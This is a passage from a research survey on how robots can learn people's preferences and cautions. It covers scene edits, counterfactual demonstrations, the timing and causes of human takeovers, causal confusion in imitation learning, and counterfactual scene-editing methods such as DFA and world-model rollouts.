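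The more likely meaning is that the three models gave broadly similar results, but the graph models were better at removing the aversion when the cup was closed. Ngui and colleagues say only that graph models "may" be better at learning how a preference depends on an object's attributes. In this test, the information about that dependence came from the contrast between the two cups. A person could create the same contrast by editing the scene to swap one cup for the other, which is easy in the researchers' extended-reality system.

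All these results come from traces that the researchers made themselves, with five random seeds for each number of traces. They have not yet run a user study, so they don't know whether people who dislike a robot's motion would move the object that explains their dislike. None of the tests involved a preference about the distance between two objects, even though such preferences are one of the main reasons for using scene edits. FERRET learns how a feature varies across the scene, but not yet how much weight the feature should have. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could show the weight by moving an object just far enough to make the motion acceptable.

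### Scene edits and counterfactual demonstrations

In a counterfactual demonstration, someone chooses one feature to change, and the person demonstrating can move differently in response. In a scene edit, the person chooses what to change while the robot's motion stays the same.

This means nobody has to suspect in advance that the laptop matters. The person made the change themselves, so they cannot overlook it or doubt that it happened. They are also free to think about the scene while watching a replay, whereas someone carrying a full cup may be concentrating on not spilling it.

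A person's choice of edit depends on convenience as well as preference. They may move a laptop because it is light but leave a heavy monitor in place, even if they are just as worried about the robot coming near it. If they dislike the robot carrying an open cup over the laptop, they could fix this by either moving the laptop or putting a lid on the cup. Leaving an object in place is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't mind how close the robot comes to it.

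A scene edit also records what the person thinks of the robot's motion, rather than how they do the task themselves. A researcher could use the edit to choose which object to test, then have the person carry the cup across the table with the object there and with it gone. If the person's path changed between the two, convenience would be a poor explanation for the edit.

### When the correction comes late

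A person can replay a scene as often as they like before editing it, but they have to push a robot while it is moving. If an arm travels at 20 centimetres per second and the person reacts a second late, it has moved 20 centimetres since the moment that bothered them. The push may then change the arm's distance to the next object more than to the laptop, and the one-feature rule would pick the wrong object. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found a similar problem in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, where late takeovers were less effective at showing a robot how to avoid the original error.

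Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into matching holes. Many people waited until the very end of the movement to correct the robot. When Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, kept only corrections from the first 90% of the planned movement, 876 remained. The task may have encouraged waiting, because in some of its errors the robot aimed only slightly to one side of the correct hole.

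The timing of corrections also depends on what people think of the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people tended to correct competent robots earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, although Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald had hypothesized that people would trust such robots more and so correct them later. A learner that treats an early push as a sign of strong dislike could therefore overestimate how much the person minds.

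A standard assumption is that people become more likely to step in as the robot's path becomes less efficient. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald predicted corrections more accurately with a model that also included other aspects of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading towards the goal. Combining the timing of a correction with the position and direction of the first contact helped identify the person's goal before they finished the correction. This combination no longer helped when the data included the latest corrections, or when the model was given the position where the person let go of the arm.

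Wang and Fitzgerald then used the robot's movement before the push as evidence. They assumed that the person's opinion of the motion gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment should score lower than the one before. In one comparison, a model trained this way predicted when the correction would come with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for a model trained on how people moved the arm afterwards. The second model was, however, among the best at inferring the goal.

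When a person pushes the robot past a laptop late, the movement before the push could similarly help show what prompted the correction. Neither study tested this directly, because both inferred where people wanted the robot to put a shape, not which feature they wanted it to be careful about.

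## Interventions while the agent is acting

In research on robots that learn while they work, "intervention" has two meanings. In one, researchers set a feature to a chosen value, or let the robot get into an unusual situation during a rollout, and then ask the person what they would do there. The other is a takeover, in which the person takes control because they dislike what the robot is doing. Researchers know what was unusual about a situation they ask about, but they have to work out why a person took over.

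### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues studied imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions without inferring a reward. In their main example, a network learns to drive from images that show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but fails on the road. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well. They call this failure causal misidentification, because the network relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of what causes them.

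Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, and the driver brakes for ten steps in a row because a pedestrian is crossing. The light is on if the driver braked at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the step where the driver starts braking and the first step after they stop, so it matches the driver 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the car has braked.

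Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver doesn't expose the problem. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the expert's previous action on the screen in the video game Pong, the network predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than before, but it scored worse when it played. Statistical analysis of the recordings didn't help either. In MountainCar, a simple task, the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once the researchers took the preceding time step into account, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, because that step already determines the current situation. A standard test would therefore have ruled out all three.

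Rollouts help because the network makes mistakes that the driver would not. If the network fails to brake, the pedestrian gets closer while the light stays off, a combination that lasted only one step in the recording. If asked what to do at that point, the driver would say to brake. If the network brakes for no reason, the light is on and the road is empty, and the driver would say to carry on. Both answers show that the driver responds to the pedestrian, not the light.

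However, a rollout can only break up correlations that came from the person's own behaviour. If a small rug surrounds a vase, a robot always comes close to the vase when it goes onto the rug, so someone still has to move the vase to separate the two features.

### Searching through the possible causes

Each feature either influences the expert's actions or doesn't, so n features give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. MountainCar has three features, counting the added previous action, and so eight sets. With 14 features there are 16,384 sets, and with 50 there are more than a quadrillion. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to cover all of them:

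π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here x is the list of features, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features belong to the set. The product x ⊙ G keeps the marked features and replaces the others with zeros. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a missing feature from one whose value is zero. The researchers drew sets at random and trained the network to predict the expert's action from the features in each set, so the finished network contains a policy for every set.

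They then ran a mixture of these policies and looked for situations where the policies disagreed:

D(x) = average over G of KL(π_G(x) ‖ π_mix(x))

π_mix is the average of all the policies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are the same. D is therefore large when a pedestrian is close and the light is off, because policies that rely on the pedestrian would brake and policies that rely on the light would not. On an empty road with the light off, the policies mostly agree, so there is little point in asking.

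The researchers asked the expert only about the situations with the largest disagreement, and scored each set of features by how well its policy predicted the answers. To avoid scoring every set separately, they gave each feature a weight and estimated a set's score from the sum of its weights. They tried some sets, updated the weights, and used the new weights to choose which sets to try next. At the end, they picked the set with the best estimated score.

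De Haan and colleagues' other method doesn't require questioning the expert. It runs each policy for a whole episode and uses the total reward, called the return, as the score. They proposed it for cases where nobody can put the expert into dangerous situations, as with a human driver. It is of little use for finding out what a person is careful about, because the return reflects a broken vase only if someone has already written a penalty for it.

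### Results with artificial experts

De Haan and colleagues tested both methods on MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In both tasks they added the expert's previous action to the features, as a stand-in for the brake light. Both methods identified the correct causes.

For comparison, they used an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner visits, and the learner trains again with these examples added. This also exposes the learner to its own mistakes, but it doesn't target the situations that would distinguish one explanation from another. With 20 targeted queries on MountainCar, the new method scored −140, losing one point for each time step before the car reached the top. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens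 of thousands on Hopper to reach scores similar to the new method's.

Expert queries only partly closed the gap to a learner that had never received the misleading feature. Scoring by return closed most of it after a few dozen episodes. It also improved scores on three Atari games, where expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues thought the queries failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. For example, a policy might agree with the expert at almost every moment and still miss the one move that decides the game.

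The method also depends on having the right features. In another MountainCar test, the researchers made each of the three inputs a mixture of the position, the speed and the previous action. This lowered the score after 20 queries from −140 to −165, because dropping an input now removed part of a real cause along with part of the misleading one. With return scoring, the score after 30 episodes fell less, from −137 to −145.

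For the Atari games, the researchers first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently, because the search would otherwise be far too large. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a later method that represents each image with 153,600 numbers, so trying every set is impossible.

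All of de Haan and colleagues' experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which can choose an action in any situation and answer any number of queries. A person would have to look at a moment from somebody else's drive and say how hard they would brake, perhaps without a good sense of the car's speed. The method needs few queries, which makes it more practical for people, but the experiments don't show how reliable people's answers would be.

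### Varying only the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which an expert provides demonstrations from many randomly chosen starting states. The method doesn't need follow-up questions or a reward.

If the experimenter chooses the starting state at random, an irrelevant feature such as the brake light has no shared history with the expert's next actions. Later in the run, almost everything is correlated because it all depends on what came before. The method keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions in the next few steps. It hides all other features from the learner.

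Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations and under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert, though it may keep some irrelevant ones. Erring toward keeping features is sensible when learning about caution, because a robot that can't see the vase can't avoid it. One assumption is that the expert reacts within a fixed number of steps, which a person who notices the vase late could violate.

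They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a two-jointed arm to a target. In both tasks, the expert was again a program. Each image included a marker that revealed the expert's previous action, such as a square that changed from green to red. The method did almost as well as covering the marker by hand on the pole task, but fell further short on the arm task, probably because the network had not separated the marker cleanly from the rest of the image.

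In the tray example, the approach amounts to varying the rooms at random and using a statistical test to decide which features to discard. If the vase and the rug always moved together, the method would keep both.

More recent work relies on prior knowledge instead of experiments. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) considered experts who can see things the learner cannot. Their methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate in simulated control tasks, but they require a diagram of which variables influence which. Someone who could draw that diagram for the tray room would already know whether the vase or the rug affects the person's route.

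### Tests with real people

Researchers have tried other ways to get this information from people. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of a person's gaze to guide the learner towards the relevant parts of an image. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets people attach markers to the objects that matter and explain in words what they are paying attention to. In one of its examples, a bowl always stands beside the cup that the robot should pick up, so the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl rather than for the cup.

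In simulation, a robot learned to pick up a red block from the left or right side of a table. When the block was in the middle, where it had never been during training, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up, while robots trained with other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. In a user study by Dai and colleagues, people given the same amount of teaching time trained a more capable robot with markers and explanations than without them.

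This is useful evidence that people can point out what matters in a task, but they have to know what matters and remember to mention it. Asking what they would do in an unusual situation could reveal a cause they had not thought to mention. No study appears to have tried de Haan and colleagues' targeted queries with real people.

### Why people take over

People who supervise robots provide another kind of evidence whenever they take over. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) proposed a formula for when people take over. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person would probably take over because they expect the robot to break the jar, but would be less likely to if the jar were plastic.

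In their model, the person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Q is the long-run score of an action in situation s, a_h is the action the person would take, and a_r is the robot's next action. The person doesn't know a_r yet, so E averages over what they think the robot might do. The number c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

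For example, suppose the penalty is 6 for breaking the glass jar and 1 for knocking over the plastic one, c is 2, and the person would avoid the jar if they took over.

| Jar | Chance of a collision, in the person's view | Expected loss | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 50% | 3 | 84% |
| Glass | 10% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Plastic | 50% | 0.5 | 7% |

Someone who trusts the robot near a glass jar behaves almost exactly like someone who distrusts it near a plastic one. Effort also matters. If taking over becomes harder and c rises to 4, the chance that the distrustful person takes over near the glass jar falls from 84% to 16%.

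Korkmaz and Bıyık also treat the absence of a takeover as evidence that the robot's behaviour was good enough. This evidence is weak when taking over is hard, for the same reason that unchanged behaviour is weak evidence in a counterfactual demonstration.

In a test of the model, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. They were in control roughly 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier data, and better than always predicting no takeover. The jars were only a thought experiment, so the study did not test whether a fragile object leads to more takeovers.

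The model depends only on the current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers from a mistake, and may misjudge what it will do.

### Takeovers after stalled progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that this history matters. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it was learning three tasks. The researchers judged the robot's progress using V, a separately trained estimate of how close each situation was to success.

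When people took over, the robot's latest action was about as good as its actions at other times. What differed was its progress over the preceding steps, which had levelled off or reversed. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore proposed a simple model:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the threshold for too little progress, and α is the higher of the two probabilities. On held-out data, the model identified 61% of the moments of takeover, but only 17.5% of its flags were correct. A rule based on the quality of the latest action identified 45%, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. Random guesses made at the true rate of takeovers were correct 8.4% of the time. Stalled progress is therefore a better clue than a single bad action, but it still predicts individual takeovers poorly.

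The instructions may have contributed to the result, because the participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The estimate V also measured only success at the task. The study did not involve fragile objects, and people may react much faster when something is about to break.

Other studies suggest that people respond to more than what the robot is doing at that moment. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of corrections depended on the robot's earlier movement. Leaving any one feature of the motion out of their model did not make its predictions much worse. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to step in when the robot had clearly stopped, whereas experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it was inefficient. One experienced operator thought the robot might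 have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

We therefore can't tell from the moment of a takeover which feature the person was worried about. Suppose a robot gets stuck on the edge of a rug near a vase, and the person takes over after a few seconds, perhaps only out of impatience. A learner that penalises whatever is close at the moment of takeover will still learn to avoid vases.

The person's next actions may not show why they intervened either. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of an operator who might take over from a robot washing a cup to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup or to finish the job. It recommends recording what triggered each takeover. People can also be clumsy when they take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that people's actions after taking control would need about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best actions would, compared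 with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

One solution is to ask people why they intervened. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a driver takes over from a simulated robot car and explains why, and a language model identifies which features the explanation refers to. *QuickLAP* tells the model that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. This avoids the main weakness of the one-feature rule for pushes, which is that it always picks the feature that changed most. However, the method depends on drivers giving accurate reasons.

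### Replaying a rollout with one object changed

Researchers could also find out why a person takes over by changing one object in the scene. Suppose they record a robot carrying a tray past a vase on a rug. They then make a second version without the vase, in which the robot moves exactly the same way. A person watches one version at a time and can take over whenever they like. If they take over more often when the vase is there, the vase contributes to their caution.

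Neither stalled progress nor the effort of taking over would explain the difference, because the robot stalls at the same points in both versions and taking over requires the same effort. But a long stall early in the recording could make people take over before the robot gets near the vase, so the recording should show steady movement up to that point.

The researchers would need many different recordings to learn about one person, because someone who rewatches a recording knows what will happen. Suppose the person takes over in six of ten recordings with the vase and in two of ten without it. If the vase made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 8% of the time. With twice as many recordings of each kind and the same rates, that probability falls to about 1%.

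The person's trust in the robot also has to be the same for both versions. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot handed people objects, including scissors and later a knife. After the robot had deliberately failed with the scissors, 18 of 20 people fetched the knife themselves, compared with only 1 of 15 after it had succeeded. The knife was the same in both cases, so researchers who ignored this history could easily attribute the difference to the wrong feature. Researchers should show the two versions in random order and end each recording before the person can see whether the robot succeeds.

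The closest experiment to this design may be in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018). Participants watched videos of a robot clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and chose whether to take over each time it reached for an object. In a model fitted to data from 222 people, takeovers were most common for the glass, less common for the can and least common for the bottles. People also took over less when they trusted the robot more, especially with the glass.

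The result fits the idea that people take over to protect fragile things, but the researchers had told participants how many points each outcome was worth. Participants lost 9 points if the robot dropped the glass, 4 if it dropped the can and none if it dropped a bottle. If the robot succeeded, they gained 3, 2 or 1 points respectively, and a takeover was worth zero. Someone who cared only about points should therefore have taken over if they thought the robot had less than a 75% chance of success with the glass, or less than a 67% chance with the can. The study shows that people respond to penalties they have been given, but it doesn't show which objects they care about themselves.

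The order of the objects also varied, and trust changed as the robot worked. In a follow-up with 201 people online, people took over for the glass 31% less often when the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last than when it started with the glass. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, they took over 71% less often.

*Willingness to take responsibility* compared how often people took over from a self-driving car when its path would sacrifice the driver and when it would sacrifice some pedestrians. Participants chose to take over significantly more often to save the driver. But the car's path also differed between the two cases, so more than one feature changed.

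No study appears to have shown people the same rollout with a single object changed and compared how often they took over. Such edits are feasible, since researchers already remove single objects from driving scenes to test models. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) removed one road user at a time from a video to find which one made a driving model stop. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes similar edits for testing newer driving models. A person with a brake pedal could watch the same kind of footage.

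## Editing what the robot sees and asking the person about the difference

Researchers can also edit a scene and run the robot in it to find out what the robot is responding to, then ask the person whether the robot should respond to it. Peng and colleagues call their method for doing this Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA).

### How the method works

In their example of the glass mug, the factory had trained the robot only on ceramic and metal ones. The user can see the robot crash into the coffee table but not the reason for it, which might be the glass, the table or the position of the mug. DFA then goes through these steps:

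1. The user confirms that the robot failed and demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
2. Software edits the scene in various ways, runs the robot's policy in each version, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act much as the user did.
3. The user watches the failed run and the edited-scene rollout, and says whether the edited feature should matter for the task.
4. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration to scenes with every other value of that feature, and the robot trains on all the copies.

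The cycle repeats until the user no longer reports a failure.

For the second step, the software describes a scene as a list of objects and their features, and solves this problem:

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ], subject to |a′ₜ − hₜ| < ε at every time step t

Here s is the original starting scene, s′ is the edited one, and Φ(s)ᵢⱼ is the value of feature j of object i. The expression 1[…] equals one if the two values differ and zero if they don't, so the sum counts the edited features. The robot's action in the edited scene is a′ₜ, the user's action in the original scene is hₜ, and ε is the largest difference allowed between them. The software changes as few features as possible to get the robot to do nearly what the user did at every step.

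Changing the mug from glass to ceramic counts as one edit, and so does changing it to metal or removing the coffee table. If more than one of these makes the robot fetch the mug as the user did, they tie for the smallest edit. The formula gives no way to choose between them, and the choice determines what the software asks the user about. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one answer, which is partly why they have the user check the result.

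The requirement that actions match can also rule out an edit that works. If the user goes to the left of the coffee table and the robot would go to the right to reach a ceramic mug, their actions don't match, although both succeed. Peng and colleagues suggest that other measures could compare whole paths instead.

The copying in the last step saves effort because the software reuses the user's recorded actions and changes only what the robot sees. In the most complex test environment, objects came in 81 colours and 29 shapes. One demonstration becomes 81 training examples if an object's colour doesn't matter, and 2,349 if its shape doesn't matter either.

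### What the study found

Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot with five people to find out whether users needed this help. Participants saw a simulated robot arm fail to put one object on another, and had to identify the relevant features without seeing a rollout in an edited scene. None did better than chance. Two listed too many features because they didn't know which ones affected the robot. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, for instance, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything other than a pan. Each person had only five tasks, so the pilot could not have detected a modest ability to identify the relevant features.

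In the main study, 20 participants each did 12 tasks across three simulated environments (240 responses). The robot failed because an object had changed, a new object had appeared, or because of something outside the list of features, such as the goal's location. In all three environments, participants identified the cause significantly more accurately when they saw an edited-scene rollout (p < .001). The improvement was largest in the robot-arm environment, which had the most features to choose from.

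The size of this improvement is uncertain for two reasons. The paper calls the study "between-subject" but describes participants answering each task without the rollout and then with it, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The significance test also assumes independent responses, although each participant gave several. A large improvement is still plausible, because the original and edited scenes differ only in the feature responsible, and the participant just has to spot the difference.

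Deciding whether the feature should matter is harder. In some tasks the researchers made it matter, for example by asking for the blue object when the edited-scene rollout showed the robot going to a red one. Participants correctly rejected such edits 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, DFA would have trained the robot to treat red and blue objects alike. Wrongly saying that a feature matters only means that the robot gets fewer extra training examples, so if the robot has to learn caution, a user who is unsure should say that the feature matters.

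The researchers told participants the goal, so the 79% measures how well people apply a given goal, not how well they report their own preferences. The demonstrations came from an oracle, a program that already knew the right behaviour. A person's demonstration would be less exact, so the software might find no edit that matches it, or only one that is larger than necessary.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the robots. They picked the right feature as often as participants had and a random one otherwise, instead of using each participant's answers directly. The robots learned more efficiently when this rate matched participants' accuracy after seeing the rollouts than when it matched their accuracy without them.

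### What the person's answer adds

Suppose a robot has learned to keep off the rug, but the person with the tray cares only about the vase. When the vase stands on the bare floor, the robot brushes past it. The person demonstrates a detour, and the software finds that the robot would take the same detour if the vase were on a rug. This shows that the robot's caution depends on the rug.

The person says the rug shouldn't matter, so the software copies the detour to scenes with the vase on a rug and on a bare floor. The robot learns to go round the vase in both. It may still make needless detours around an empty rug, because every copy includes a vase.

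The person has demonstrated only the detour in the original room. Everything else comes from their answer to a feature query, which is a request to say whether a named feature matters. In a counterfactual demonstration, they would have crossed the room again with the rug in place. Here their answer replaces that second crossing, and if it is wrong, every copied action may be wrong too. An experimenter could check by setting up one of the copied scenes for real and asking the person to cross it. If they took a different route from the copied one, the robot shouldn't train on those copies.

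A yes-or-no answer can also be too coarse. Someone who says the mug's material doesn't matter may want the robot to fetch the mug whatever it is made of, but still handle glass more gently. DFA copies the same movements to every material, so a demonstration with a ceramic mug will teach the robot to handle glass as if it were ceramic, while one with a glass mug will only make it too gentle with ceramic. Peng and colleagues mention the related limit that a user may want the robot to treat blue and green objects alike but red ones differently.

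### Finding features without a fixed list

DFA needs a list of features and their possible values, and software that can edit each feature. The search can't find a cause of failure that isn't on the list.

Language models can suggest features that a designer left out. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model proposes these features, and the learner checks whether a reward that includes them explains the user's demonstrations. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), the language model looks for a hidden preference, such as "avoid electronics", when the instruction can't explain why a person's behaviour changed. Both methods rely on the model's general knowledge of what people care about, so they are more likely to find common concerns than personal ones.

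More recent systems can also propose the edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used a detector to find the objects in a camera image and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to suggest a change that suited the scene, so nobody had to write out a list of values. For example, the model would add a pedestrian only where there was a crosswalk. An image editor then made the change, while the car's route and past motion stayed the same. The researchers used the edits to find which parts of the driving network responded to things like traffic lights and stop signs, but did not ask anyone whether the network should respond to them.

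They also found that the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the network's internal features, and its interactions with the route and past motion accounted for another 18.5%. An edit to the image may therefore have no effect on one route but a clear effect on another, so a search that starts from a single failure can miss the effect.

### Shortening the search

Peng and colleagues tried edits exhaustively. In a scene with four objects, 81 colours and 29 shapes, there are 432 ways to change one colour or shape and 78,944 ways to change two, and testing each edit requires a rollout. They shortened the search by first checking whether an object's presence affected the robot, and only then trying its possible colours and shapes.

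D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, found a cheaper way to measure what a robot depends on. They take moments from recorded demonstrations, edit the image, and calculate how much the policy's next action changes:

d = average over t of ‖N(aₜ edited) − N(aₜ original)‖

N puts the parts of an action, such as the movements of different joints, on a common scale, and ‖…‖ is the size of the difference. They call d the action drift. The robot doesn't have to carry out the task in the edited scene. Measuring the drift for tens of thousands of samples took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

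In two simulated tasks with cubes, changes that caused more drift also made the robot fail more often (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95). The researchers then copied the original actions onto a small set of edited scenes, much as DFA does. In one task, 20 examples chosen for large and varied drift raised success in altered scenes from 30% to 96%, while 20 random examples raised it to 56%. In the other task, 30 chosen examples raised success from 32% to 76%, while 30 random ones raised it to 60%.

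Action drift could help DFA decide which edits to try first. But it can't reveal a dependence on something that none of the edits change, and a small drift at each moment can still add up to a failure. D'urso and colleagues also decided themselves which changes were irrelevant. One was a patch of cloth under the cubes, which would matter to someone who wanted to keep the cloth clean.

### Edits that look wrong

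A robot may respond to a flaw in the edited image instead of to the feature that was changed. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images according to written instructions. They generated four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picked the best one or rejected them all. They then predicted the robot's success rate from how unfamiliar the edited images were to its policy. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another, over 12 kinds of change and more than 500 trials with a real robot.

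The edits still had some flaws. Changing the lighting left the shadows as they were, and a new object could look inconsistent between the overhead and wrist cameras. Editing an image also can't change anything invisible, such as an object's weight.

One could check for editing flaws by having the editor redraw the glass mug as another glass mug. If that alone changes the robot's behaviour, its response to a ceramic mug is weak evidence about the effect of the material.

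### Rollouts in generated video

An edited image shows only the start of a task. Peng and colleagues could run the rest in a simulator, but nobody has a simulator of the user's kitchen. A world model might replace the simulator. It is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next, given the robot's actions.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) combines a world model with image editing. One model edits the overhead camera's view, and another generates matching views for the other cameras, which addresses the mismatch between cameras in Majumdar and colleagues' edits. A video model then predicts what happens as the policy acts. For one policy, the researchers compared the effects of new objects to handle, new backgrounds, and small and large distracting objects. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but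 correlated well with them (0.86), though there were too few conditions to establish the correlation precisely.

The system also exposed a lack of caution. In one edited scene, a robot tasked with closing a laptop shut it without first removing a pair of scissors, and it did the same when the researchers set up the scene with real props. However, the generated rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

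DFA needs a more exact prediction, namely whether one particular edit would change the outcome. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other world models on this. The researchers changed the position, orientation or size of an object in a conventional simulator, and selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The best world model for each kind of change correctly predicted which scene was harder in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Rerunning the simulator itself gave the same order at least 95% of the time.

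The models also underestimated the size of the difference in 95.2% of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. With a model like these, DFA's search could easily identify the wrong feature as the cause, and the user would then answer a question about something unrelated to the failure.

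Part of the problem is that world models tend to show failing actions as successes, though how often varies a lot between models. In *MiraBench* (2026), one model wrongly showed success in 60.0% of the clips where a change should have caused failure, and another did so in none. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, carrying them out, and training a model on the results. The share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to an average of 38% across four training runs. In the run they examined most closely, however, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. The training also requires running the failing actions in a simulator or on a real robot, which is some of the work that generated rollouts are supposed to save.

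None of these studies of generated scenes and rollouts asked users whether the edited feature should matter to them. The people in Google DeepMind's study judged only whether the robot had succeeded. Tung and colleagues did ask 25 people about their preferences in specially designed scenes, but by having them compare robot paths. As edits become easier to make, software will be able to find many more dependencies than a person has time to judge. It would make sense to ask first about edits that greatly change the robot's actions near something that could break or spill, since a wrong guess there would do the most harm.

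## Comparison queries and counterfactual demonstrations compared

Once software can build a scene and show a robot moving through it, the person may not need to carry the tray. They could watch the robot take the short route and then the detour, and say which they prefer. Watching and choosing is easier than acting, so a counterfactual demonstration is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something that a comparison query in the same scene would not.

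### What one answer reveals

Under the Boltzmann model, a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Σᵢ wᵢ [φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)]))

The weights affect the answer only through the sum of the weighted feature differences. If A is longer than B, further from the vase and off the rug, the answer reflects all three differences together. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers.

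How much of that bit the learner gets depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the answer:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose V (the person minds the vase) and R (they mind the rug) are equally likely, with the same penalties as before and β = 1. In the original scene, the probability of a detour is 0.88 under both, so the answer gives 0 bits about which is true. With the vase removed, the probability is 0.12 under V and 0.88 under R, so the answer gives 1 − 0.53, or about 0.47 bits.

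These figures are the same whether the person walks one of the two routes or picks one on a screen, because the model gives both choices the same probabilities. The altered scene, rather than the type of feedback, therefore separates the explanations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* includes a proof that no kind of feedback from one environment can reveal a change in the weights if the reward difference between every two possible paths stays the same. In the original room, moving some of the penalty from the vase to the rug is such a change.

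The equality assumes that people act and compare equally reliably. If someone compares routes at β = 2, their answer provides 0.87 bits of information. If the same person walks at β = 0.5 because the tray is heavy and distracting, their choice of route provides only 0.16 bits.

### Wrong features from many comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of what goes wrong when comparisons don't separate the features. Simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch a person's itch. For each task, a program used the true reward to compare every pair among 324 runs, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a network to predict these preferences, then trained a robot to maximise the network's reward.

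| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding runs, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, good runs happened to be slightly faster, and the robot learned to spin its arm. In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than a robot trained on the true reward, which shows that the robot failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because it had failed to maximise that reward.

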